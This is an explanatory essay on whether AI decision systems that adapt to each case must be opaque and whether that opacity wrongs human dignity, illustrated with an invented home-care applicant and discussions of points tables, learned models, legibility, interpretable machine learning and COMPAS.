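# Adaptive AI systems, opacity and human dignity

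## The claimed conflict and the argument behind it

An adaptive system tailors its treatment of each case to the details of that case, or changes as new data come in, whereas a fixed system applies one rule set in advance. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes adaptive systems cheap to run for millions of people at once. Many of these systems are also opaque, meaning that the people concerned cannot find out, or cannot understand, why the system gave its result. The results can matter a great deal. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of a refused credit card, a donor organ that goes to another patient and a denial of bail.

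One argument is that systems cannot fit people this closely without being opaque, and that the close fit does not justify the opacity. On this view, people who cannot understand the decisions that govern their lives suffer an injury to their dignity. Dignity here means, roughly, their standing as persons whom nobody may treat merely as things to manage. If that is right, a society has to choose between systems that fit everyone and decisions that people can understand.

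### Ana and the three offices

Ana is an invented applicant for home care. She is 79 and lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. She has a heart condition that leaves her breathless on some days, though she is fairly well on others. Last winter she fell on the stairs, and the neighbour who used to bring her shopping has moved away. She asks her local authority for fourteen hours of help a week, which makes her a decision subject, the person a decision is about. Three different offices might handle her request.

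Office A uses a published points table. An assessor visits, marks what Ana can do without help, adds up the points and reads the hours off a scale. German care insurance has worked much like this since January 2017, though its points lead to one of five care grades and not directly to hours. *Die Selbstständigkeit als Maß der Pflegebedürftigkeit*, a guide from the Medizinischer Dienst, which assesses claimants, lists six areas of life with fixed weights, such as 40% for self-care and 10% for mobility. For climbing stairs, a person gets 0 points if they need no help, 1 if they can climb alone but need company because of the risk of a fall, and 2 if they can climb only when someone holds or supports them.

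Ana would probably get a 1. She can look up the row, check the sum, and argue for a 2 because on bad days somebody has to hold her. But under the guide, assessors must score stair-climbing regardless of the claimant's housing. This reasonably gives two people with the same difficulty the same score wherever they live, but it also ignores Ana's three flights of stairs. Pflegekompass Magazin's *Pflegegrad Punkte Tabelle* puts the threshold between grades 2 and 3 at 47.5 points out of 100, so a small disagreement over one item can also decide the grade.

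Office B feeds several hundred facts about Ana, including her age, diagnoses, hospital stays, address and earlier contacts with the authority, into a model that software has built from thousands of past cases. The model returns eleven hours. It can account for combinations that no table lists, such as a heart condition together with a recent fall and a third-floor flat. It gives the same answer to the same data every time, and each additional applicant costs the office almost nothing. But when Ana asks why she got eleven hours and not fourteen, the office can only repeat the number. She cannot tell whether the neighbour's departure made any difference, or was even in the data.

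Her worry has precedents. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes American home-care programmes in which algorithms replaced human assessors. Critics blamed the algorithms for cuts in care hours so severe that some people skipped meals or developed body sores. The algorithms scored people using medical records that could leave out conditions such as diabetes, and in some cases the public could not see how the scoring worked. Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who developed one such algorithm, replied that it was meant to share out resources equitably and did not dictate how many hours a person needed.

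Office C sends an official with wide discretion. She climbs the three flights herself, hears about the neighbour over the kitchen table and decides. She can consider anything about Ana's life, and Ana can ask for reasons on the spot. But the hours of care Ana gets depend on which official comes. Dutch home-care nurses assess needs in roughly this way, without guidelines for the assessment itself. *Practice variation among home care nurses* (Brabers, de Groot and Groenewegen, 2019) cites an earlier study in which nurses judged the same written case to need anything from 4 to 13 hours a week. The paper adds that variation is not bad in itself, because it can also be a sign that nurses attend to the individual patient. Differences between patients cannot explain the range in the earlier study, though, because every nurse assessed the same case.

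Officials also run short of time. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a study of caseworkers who allocate scarce housing to homeless people, draws on earlier research for the idea that such officials handle routine cases with simplified rules of thumb. An official may therefore still judge Ana by an unwritten points table.

Arkansas has tried or considered something close to each of these offices' methods. Nurses there set hours of care at their own discretion until 2016, according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. In January 2016 the state began to set hours with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* records that a court barred its use in May 2018 because the state had not given proper notice of what the change involved. Lawyers for the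 disabled plaintiffs argued that nurses could go back to deciding, but federal officials refused to approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The state's own plan, described in Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*, was to add up the minutes of help that each person needed with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing, which is essentially office A's method. The 2016 algorithm matches office B's method less closely, since the department does not describe it as one that software had learned from data.

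### What a learned model is

Office B's model comes from machine learning, so nobody writes its rules. Programmers give software a large set of past cases with known outcomes, and the software adjusts the model's many internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs come close to those outcomes.

An unusually well-documented example comes from Rotterdam, which from 2017 to 2021 used a learned model to rank its welfare recipients, some 30,000 people, by their risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model, its code and its training data. The training data described people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and the fraud label also covered honest mistakes. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective judgements, such as comments on physical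 appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of at most nine questions whose answers lead to an end point, or "leaf", that holds a number. The software added up the numbers from all the trees and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. The city referred the highest-scoring tenth of recipients for investigation.

A model of this type for home care would compute

hours = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x),

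where x is everything in Ana's record and each f is one tree. The software builds the trees in order, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left behind. Suppose that tree 212 sends people over 75 with two recent hospital stays and no partner to a leaf worth 0.04 hours. That figure does not mean that such people need two and a half minutes more care. It is the amount that reduced the error left over after 211 other trees, and with different earlier trees it would have been a different amount. No one chose it for a reason that anyone could now repeat to Ana. The whole model holds at most 4,500 questions, so a patient clerk could trace her path through it by hand, arrive at exactly eleven hours, and still have no idea why eleven was the right number.

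The Lighthouse journalists had the model on their own computers, but they still worked out the effect of a characteristic by experiment. To test how gender affected scores, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the results. The people who were scored could not run such tests and could not get a meaningful explanation. Rotterdam's case shows how these models work, but it is weak evidence of how accurate they can be, because this model was poor. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The city suspended the model in 2021.

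Much simpler models can also produce categories that are hard to read as reasons. Japan's care insurance estimates how long a person's care will take with a tree model based on a 1995 time study, according to *Persistence and irreversibility of care-demanding status* (Mikoshiba, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025). A trained official fills in 74 items, an algorithm proposes a level of care, and a committee of specialists makes the final decision. Yet the algorithm's levels "do not correspond to clinical prototypes", according to *Impact of home and community-based services on hospitalisation and institutionalisation*. People are placed in the same level because their estimated minutes of care are similar, and a doctor would not recognise them as one type of patient.

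A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also a learned model, but a far less specialised one. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. It commonly has billions of parameters, and no short list of questions connects them to an answer. Office B's model accepts a fixed set of fields and returns only a number. A language model can take Ana's own letter, including what she says about the stairs and the neighbour, and return a proposed number of hours, a summary for the official or a reply to Ana. It can also write out reasons, but these are generated text too and may not match what produced the number. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not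 understand how our own AI creations work".

Language models have made the question urgent. An official used to spend an afternoon considering each applicant's circumstances, and software can now imitate that attention in very little time.

### The argument in three premises

The case for a conflict joins together claims that different writers have made separately:

1. Serving everyone well at scale requires adapting to particulars.
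2. Adapting that closely requires processes that people cannot understand.
3. Dignity requires that people can understand the decisions that shape their lives.

Therefore universal adaptability and dignity conflict.

The argument for adaptation starts from a complaint about fixed systems. *Scaling what used not to scale*, an essay on the ideas of Sahil, who began a project called Live Theory, compares such systems to mass-produced trousers, which come in several sizes but fit nobody exactly. A system for the whole world gives solutions that "fit moderately well for everyone", and on this account adjustable settings do not solve the problem. Office A could add rows for lifts and neighbours to its table, but the next applicant would need another row. In the essay's view, AI could provide infrastructure that adapts to each context and still reaches everybody.

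For the link between adaptation and opacity, the usual ground is machine learning itself. Müller writes that a system which learns from data will typically be opaque even to experts, who do not know which pattern it has picked up, and that the pattern can change when new data arrive. (Opacity also has other sources, such as plain secrecy.)

The premise about dignity is that dignity is at stake in how the authority reaches its decision, as well as in the care itself, and that Ana has a claim to understand the decision even if the hours are right. Japan's care insurance officially aims to help older people "to maintain dignity and an independent daily life routine", but that aim could be read as covering only baths, meals and company. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, raised a related political worry. As Müller reports it, democratic decision-making has a fundamental problem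 if it relies on a system that is supposedly superior to humans and cannot explain its decisions.

The reasoning is valid, which means only that anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. A system that serves everyone well at scale must adapt closely, so people cannot understand it, and it therefore fails a condition of dignity. The argument needs all three premises. If a fixed table could serve everyone well, Ana could have office A's clarity without losing anything. If close adaptation left decisions understandable, an improved office B could give her eleven hours and explain why. If dignity depended not on understanding but on something else, such as a fair hearing or simply enough help, office B's failure to explain its decision might be a nuisance or a political problem without injuring her dignity.

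The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. An engineer may be unable to say how 500 trees add up to eleven hours, while Ana wants to know which facts about her counted and whether they were true. If the premise about adaptation concerns the engineer's problem and the premise about dignity concerns Ana's, both can be true without implying a conflict.

"Conflict" is also ambiguous. In the strict sense, it means that no system can both fit everyone closely enough and be understandable enough. A single system that did both would refute this. In a weaker sense, it means a trade-off, in which a closer fit brings some loss of understanding among the best systems anyone can build at a given time. A single good system would not refute a trade-off, and the useful question becomes how much fit people must give up to understand the system. Suppose office B's model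 misses people's real needs by an hour a week on average, and the best model that Ana could follow misses by an hour and a quarter. Ana might gladly accept the extra fifteen minutes in exchange for understanding the model, but she might not if the gap were six hours.

A trade-off becomes a strict conflict when each side has a minimum and no system meets both, so it matters how high the minimums are. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that human-centric AI requires a "minimum viable level" of human understanding. That level could be well below a full understanding of the model.

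Every premise uses "requires", so together they imply the strict conflict. Many people who find the premises plausible may believe only that good service usually needs adaptation and that adaptive systems are usually opaque. These weaker claims do not imply that systems that provide good service are usually opaque. Most adaptive systems could be opaque even if most of the few that serve people like Ana well are not.

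## Two ways to serve millions: fixed rules and case-by-case adaptation

The argument's first premise is that serving everyone well at scale requires adapting to particular cases. Until recently, an organisation serving millions of people had little choice but to use the same structure everywhere, such as a form, a table or a unit of measurement, and accept that it fitted some of them badly. Testing the premise means asking what is lost by using one structure for everyone and whether only adaptation can recover it.

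### Copying a fixed structure

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott described how states learned to copy structures. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) summarises his argument. One of his examples is a small road in Connecticut that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Each name tells local people the most useful thing about the road, which is where it takes them. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so if a driver is bleeding after a crash on "the Durham Road", the ambulance dispatcher can't tell which road that is. The state calls the road between Durham and Guilford Route 77, a name that means the same thing to everyone, including strangers.

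Scott calls this legibility. A place or population is legible when officials can understand it without a local guide. Inherited surnames helped in the same way. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants in 1427, a third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside, where officials seldom came and neighbours already knew each other.

The simplified picture can also damage what it describes. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says that their health suffered for more than a century. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, all the same age. Yields were excellent for nearly a hundred years, but then the soil wore out, and storms and disease did far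 more harm than in the old forest.

People can also be harmed when officials know too little about them. Scott himself notes that the state needs legibility to deliver benefits to people with a particular disability, just as it does to watch political enemies. The economist Brad DeLong developed this point in his reply for Cato Unbound, *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010). In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that private individuals were drawing away his soldiers for their own business. DeLong identifies these individuals as great landlords, who used the soldiers as enforcers on their estates. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died, wrote to one such landlord as a "wretched slave" begging for mercy, although he was legally free. The emperor did not know enough about what happened on the estates to protect him. Ana is in a milder version of Anoup's position, because an office that does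 not know her neighbour has moved away will not send anyone to do her shopping.

So any office that helps Ana has to gather information about her, but how much detail must it lose in doing so? The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that data always loses some detail. Strangers must be able to understand it and combine it across many places, so whoever collects it must remove what makes sense only locally. Nguyen gives each student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments, which draw on hours of shared discussion. A university can average thousands of grades but can do almost nothing with thousands of comments.

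Land measurement went through the same change. A "hide" was as much land as an average family needed to live on, so an assessor had to know the soil, the fish, the deer and the effects of a drought year. Measuring land in acres requires none of that knowledge, and a distant official can check the result. Societies tended to move from hides to acres as large central bureaucracies took over from local government.

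Nguyen's argument supports the first premise, but only for services in which the missing context matters to the result. The United States lets people vote at 18, although some mature earlier than others. Few would want officials to examine each young person's maturity first, even if they were good at it. Home care is different because the hours are supposed to meet a need, which depends on things like stairs and neighbours.

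The argument also counts against office B's learned model. Nguyen points out that engineers can train a model only on outcomes that somebody has recorded at scale. A model of student success therefore predicts grades or graduation, because no large dataset records which students became wiser. Office B's model may distinguish thousands of kinds of applicant, but only by facts already recorded in a database. It can adapt closely to Ana's record, but it can't take account of anything about her that the record leaves out.

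### A separate rule for each person

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, drivers know exactly how fast they may go, but the limit is the same on an empty road as in a storm. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, what is required can depend on the conditions, but drivers may not know what that was until a court decides.

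In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat propose varying legal rules from person to person. A safe and experienced driver might have a higher speed limit than a reckless one, and a buyer who tends to misjudge contracts might get more protection than a professional. The main attraction is that the rules would fit each person better, though some people also believe that individual treatment in itself honours a person's dignity.

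In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett (2017) apply the idea to individual situations. Lawmakers would set a complex goal, and machines would translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios", which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. For example, a car might display a speed limit of 84 km/h, calculated for the driver, the bend and the rain. They expect micro-directives to provide the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

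However, the driver understands the command perfectly but may still have no idea why it is 84. Office B's answer to Ana, eleven hours, is clear in the same limited way. A published rule also lets people check how the authorities have treated them. If the posted limit is 100, a driver fined for doing 95 knows that something has gone wrong. But if every driver has a different limit that changes by the minute, nobody at the roadside can tell a mistake from a correct instruction.

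Applying a fixed rule can also depend on an opaque device. Nguyen mentions the American blood alcohol limit of 0.08%, which is crude, since some people are impaired below it and others only above it, but anyone with a breathalyser can apply it. But a driver who disputes the reading has to dispute the device. According to *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023), breathalyser companies and courts often refuse to let defendants examine the devices or their source code, and the few disclosure orders have usually followed many years of expensive legal battles. With micro-directives, software would also set the limit itself.

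### Building structure on demand

Live Theory, the project that objects to systems that fit everyone only moderately well, goes beyond computing rules. Its central claim is that people share fixed formats, such as file types, calendars and mathematical notation, because translating between private ones has always taken a lot of skilled attention. If AI makes that attention abundant, each person or community could keep its own way of doing things and let software build a connection whenever two of them meet.

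Today, for example, a website's server sends roughly the same source files to every visitor, and the visitor's browser displays them. Under the proposal, the site's owner would instead store a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, perhaps with some formal parts. It might describe the information on offer, a rough layout, the terms and any important warnings. The visitor would also have a prompt, describing their tastes, background and favourite sites. When the visitor opened the site, a model would combine the two prompts and write a page for that visitor alone, about as quickly as a page loads today.

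The calendar example does away with even shared units of time. People now arrange meetings on a shared grid of days and hours. They could divide the week differently, into six 28-hour days instead of seven 24-hour ones, but it would still be the standard 168-hour week. Sahil imagines communities that keep time by tree rings, tides or the migration of whales. One person might have a season for meeting people that lasts several weeks, while another wants important meetings to come before meals. Each broadcasts an informal wish, which Sahil calls a prayer because the sender does not try to control how the software carries it out. AI in the background matches the wishes and brings the two people together. Sahil says they "get more lucky" this way, rather than gaining more control.

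The people involved would probably each find their own side easier to follow than they do now, because everything would reach them in their own terms, but what the model does between them would be harder to follow. Suppose an online pharmacy's prompt includes a warning that a remedy is unsafe for people with heart conditions, and Ana has asked for short, cheerful pages in hers. The model might soften the warning or drop it. Neither would notice, because the pharmacy never sees Ana's page and Ana never sees the pharmacy's prompt. On an ordinary website, anyone can open the page and check that the warning is there.

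The calendar has a similar problem. If a month passes and the software has not found Ana an appointment with her doctor, she has no grid of slots to check, so she cannot tell whether the doctor is busy or the software misread what she wanted.

People already accept mediation they cannot follow. Two people who talk through an interpreter cannot check the interpreter's grammar, but they soon notice if the replies make no sense, and they can ask again. Matching by wishes seems tolerable when mistakes are likewise noticed quickly and do little harm, as in arranging a meeting between friends but not in delivering medical warnings. Under the proposal, critical logistics and security may still need conventional control systems, which leaves some room for this distinction. Live Theory remains largely a vision with some prototypes, so there is little evidence about how often its translations would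 go wrong.

Its example for public regulation is close to micro-directives. A building code would state only a goal, such as that 90% of new houses should withstand a once-in-a-century disaster. AI would then tell each builder whether their plan was good enough for the area. Anyone could read that goal, but an individual builder could not work out from it what to do, because a tenth of the houses may fall short. Someone or something has to decide which ones, and under this proposal that could easily be the software.

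### Ashby's law and the income tax

A result from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, appears to prove that a few fixed responses cannot serve everyone well. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By variety he meant the number of different kinds of something. In its simplest form the law is

V(O) ≥ V(D) / V(R),

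where V(D) is the variety of disturbances, meaning the situations that a regulator has to deal with, V(R) is the variety of its responses, and V(O) is the variety of outcomes that remain.

If an authority has ten care packages for 1,000 kinds of applicant, at least one package must go to 100 or more kinds. If the same package works out differently for each kind, those applicants end up in at least 100 different conditions. With five packages, the number of German care grades, the minimum would be 200. The authority would need 1,000 packages to bring every kind of applicant to the same good result.

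The law assumes that one response never produces the same outcome in two different situations, which is often false in home care. A delivery of groceries fills the fridge whether the applicant has a bad heart or a bad hip. If each package has the same result for up to five kinds of applicant, the minimum falls from 100 outcomes to 20. The law also gives a number of different outcomes without measuring how much they differ, so all 100 could be acceptable. And that number is only a minimum, so an authority with 1,000 packages will still do badly if it cannot tell which applicant needs which.

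Even where the assumption holds, the law cannot show that good service has to be hard to understand. It counts the responses and places no limit on how simple the rule for choosing among them can be. Consider an income tax that takes nothing from the first €10,000, 20% of the next €30,000 and 40% of anything above that. For an income of y euros, the tax is

T(y) = 0.2 × max(0, y − 10,000) + 0.2 × max(0, y − 40,000).

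Someone who earns €25,000 pays €3,000 in tax, and someone who earns €52,000 pays €10,800. Every extra euro above €10,000 changes the amount, so incomes in whole euros up to a million produce 990,000 different tax bills. The schedule fits on a postcard, and taxpayers can check their own bills with a calculator.

A care authority could try the same thing. It might grant six hours a week to everyone who qualifies, one more for each flight of stairs without a lift, three more after a recent fall and two more if nobody else brings the shopping. Ana would get 6 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 14 hours, and she could see how many hours each fact added. Longer lists can make very fine distinctions. Twenty yes-or-no questions separate people into 1,048,576 groups, and with suitable weights every group would get a different number of hours.

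The first premise is therefore too strong if "adapting" means doing something other than applying a rule fixed in advance. Good service may well require different results for different people, but a fixed formula can deliver them.

### What a formula leaves out

Live Theory replies to this with Sahil's call for tools that have "adaptivity beyond formal variables/parameters", meaning adaptation that does more than fill in the variables a designer thought to include. The income tax works because legislators have decided in advance that income is what matters, and because income is measured in a common unit. The care formula has the same weakness as office A's table, because the next applicant may need a line that nobody has written, and the authority will probably add it only after serving somebody badly.

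Facts can also matter in combination, as Ana's stairs and weak heart do, and a formula that only adds up separate lines will miss this. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a formula with a line for every combination that might matter would no longer fit on a postcard.

Cheap language models strengthen the reply considerably. Nguyen describes a blank box for notes in his university's grading database. He can type anything in it, but the system cannot add the notes up, so they have mostly disappeared by the time senior administrators see any figures. Software can now read a million such notes and respond to each one. That removes a long-standing practical excuse for ignoring what people write in the box, although the software may not read the notes well.

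Still, the reply shows only that a formula may not be enough alone. An authority could use the formula for what it covers and have an official adjust the hours, with a written reason, when a letter raises something the formula omits. Ana might then get fourteen hours from the formula and one more because she needs somebody with her on the stairs on bad days. The first premise is then reduced to the claim that serving everyone well requires some way to respond to facts that nobody listed beforehand. Responding to them is probably a small task for an ordinary salary tax and a large one for home care.

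### One adaptive system everywhere

Adaptation may also produce less variety than it seems to. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* applies Scott's argument to software, which sorts people and places into simplified categories much faster than officials could. The essay adds that AI can make the world legible to a machine without making it legible to the person in charge. If many organisations buy the same system, they all sort people into the same categories. Even if Office B's model treats Ana differently from every other applicant, she may get the same treatment wherever she applies.

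Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision is not usually a serious wrong merely because it is arbitrary. An employer who rejects someone for a silly reason does limited harm, since the next employer may not reject them for it. But if many employers use one algorithm, or several algorithms built from the same data, the same silly reason can shut a person out of a whole field of work.

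A lender's average error rate does not show whether the people it wrongly refuses can borrow elsewhere. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse the same person in one case out of 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they use the same model, all three refuse the same 100 people out of 1,000, even though each lender's error rate is still 10%.

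Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They consistently found cases that every available system got wrong, and improving individual systems rarely made such cases less common. They also found that, in skin diagnosis, the models' failures coincided differently across racial groups, a disparity that did not appear among human doctors. Most tasks were things like recognising spoken commands, so the study is only indirect evidence about loans or care.

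Language models seem to share mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of four-option test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This is awkward for Live Theory, because communities could keep their own calendars and notations while relying on a few models with similar errors for all the translation between them.

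A national points table is uniform too, and an applicant who loses out under it loses out in every town. But the offices differ in what Ana can do next. At office C, where an official decides, she can ask for a second visit and may get somebody who sees her situation differently. At office B, a new application with the same data produces eleven hours again. Office A's table will also give the same result, but Ana can point to the row that ignores her stairs and campaign to change it for everyone in her position.

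## Whether adaptation requires opacity

At office B, a learned model gives Ana eleven hours of care a week, and nobody can tell her why. The argument's second premise is that this is unavoidable, because a system that adapts closely enough to serve people well must work in ways they cannot understand. Many engineers believe something similar. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) says that a number of experts have seen interpretability fall as predictive performance rises, so people who build critical systems have to choose which to put first. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off.

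### Kinds of opacity

Ana might fail to understand a decision for several reasons. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine learning.

Adaptation could make a model more complex, but it does not cause secrecy or a lack of technical knowledge. A model that distinguishes thousands of kinds of applicant may have so many parts that even its engineers cannot see what they do together. Secrecy can occur without adaptation. Office A could lock its points table in a drawer, and Ana would then know as little about her score as she does at office B. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this kind "shallow opacity", as when a bank tells a customer that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons. Ana may also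 be unable to read a formula with logarithms in it, even if the formula has not changed in twenty years, but a welfare adviser could read it for her.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it, except that it has too many connections to work through. It is opaque in principle if no human could understand it, for example because its layers have no meaning that people can fully identify.

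The premise requires adaptive systems to be opaque in principle. If better tools, more time or a simpler model would let people understand a system that fits them just as well, adaptation doesn't require opacity. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, which would be enough to support the premise if office B had to use such a system. But they also accept that small models can be transparent, so the premise depends on how much worse a small model would serve Ana.

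Müller uses the term "deep opacity" for a kind of opacity that no choice of model can remove. Nobody can know what future methods might reveal from Ana's record, especially when it is combined with other data, so she cannot give fully informed consent to its use. However, this problem comes from the data, and it would be just as serious if office A held the same record and applied only its points table.

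### What an interpretable model costs

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. Let F be all the models that an office could use and G the interpretable ones among them. Let L be a model's loss, meaning its average error on a set of past cases. Then

cost of interpretability = (lowest L in G) − (lowest L in F).

On the same data, the best model in G cannot outperform the best model in F, because every model in G is also in F. They perform equally well if one of the best models in F is interpretable.

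A small example has four past applicants and two facts about each. The flexible model can assign any number of hours to each combination of facts, while the interpretable model must start from a base number and add a fixed amount for each fact.

| Applicant | Hours needed | Flexible model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stairs nor weak heart | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stairs without a lift | 7 | 7 | 7 |
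| Weak heart | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 14 | 14 | 9 |

The interpretable model starts from six hours and adds one for stairs and two for a weak heart. It is five hours short for the last applicant and exact for the other three, so its average error is 1.25 hours, which is the accuracy lost by making the model interpretable. No other amounts would lower this average, because the two facts together add five hours more than they do separately (14 − 7 − 8 + 6 = 5), and changing the amounts only moves that error from one applicant to another.

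Suppose the office allows a fourth line, which adds five hours for anyone with both stairs and a weak heart. The average error falls to zero, so requiring an interpretable model no longer reduces accuracy, and the formula still fits on a postcard. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on which models count as interpretable. Even with many more facts, a formula needs extra lines only for the combinations that matter, and software can look for those combinations.

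The example also shows that an average can make an error seem tolerable when all of it falls on one person. The average error is 1.25 hours, but only the applicant most like Ana is affected.

In most real problems, many models are almost equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model whose loss is close to the lowest possible:

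R(e) = all f in F with L(f) ≤ (lowest L in F) + e.

If this set contains even one interpretable model, the office could use it and increase its average error by no more than e, which might be set at fifteen minutes a week.

Rudin argues that finite data often allow a large Rashomon set, meaning many models that perform about equally well, and that a large set probably contains an interpretable model. Semenova and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised case where 1% of 100,000 possible models are good, a random selection of 526 has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. But interpretable models are not a random selection, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. A large Rashomon set could consist entirely of slightly different versions of the same opaque model.

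*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy check before searching for a simple model, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the search is more likely to succeed.

The search can still be hard. One method that Rudin describes looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules,

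where λ is the amount of accuracy that the designer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the software adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind can take an impractically long time to solve exactly, although newer algorithms have solved some of them in minutes. Many organisations also have no analyst who can build such models. An office could thus use an opaque model even where a good interpretable one exists, simply because the opaque one is easier to build.

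### Why a simpler model can do better on new cases

The three-line formula can never fit past cases better than the flexible model, but the office needs to serve new applicants. In the example, the 14 hours came from a single person. If that person was having an unusually bad month, and later applicants with stairs and a weak heart need only nine hours, the flexible model will give them five hours too many and the formula will be exactly right. The formula's average error was 1.25 hours larger than the flexible model's on the old cases, and on four new cases like them it will be 1.25 hours smaller. If 14 hours was typical, the flexible model will remain more accurate. One case cannot show which is true, so engineers test models on data they kept out of the training.

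The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them matches the past by luck. A standard result, which Semenova and colleagues use in their theorem, puts a limit on this. For N models and n past cases, the error rates on past and new cases will very probably differ by no more than

√[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Take 1,000 past cases and a δ of 5%. For a class of 1,000 models, the limit is about 7 percentage points. For a class of 10³⁰ models, it is about 19. These are worst cases, and flexible models often do much better. With a million past cases, the limit for the larger class falls to 0.6 points, so a national authority has less reason than a small town to fear a flexible model.

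Semenova and colleagues also tested the effect of allowing increasingly complex models on 52 real datasets. In all 52, the lowest error on the training data first fell and then stayed roughly level, while good models became an ever smaller share of those available.

### COMPAS and the case against black boxes

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a model that software learned from data and that has only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

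- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone of any age with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

This is good evidence that over a hundred extra factors need not improve a prediction, but it is weaker evidence about learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks from its documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy. Rudin also cites other studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable models predicted rearrest about equally well, but this could be because rearrest is hard for any model to predict. The need for care may depend more on combinations of facts like those in Ana's case.

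A long list of factors also creates data-entry errors that tests on clean data do not show. If a clerk enters 130 facts, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Such mistakes have sometimes changed the outcome of bail decisions. Someone who can see the formula and the entries may notice the mistakes.

Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. If the explanation always matched the model, the office could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. An explanation can also predict the results correctly but give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, and that model used race. COMPAS itself may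 not have used race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data.

Rudin's claim is mainly about data that consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could interpret the models, notice false assumptions and correct the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, interpretable models did as well as black boxes with explanations. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but one researcher's experience cannot show that there are none.

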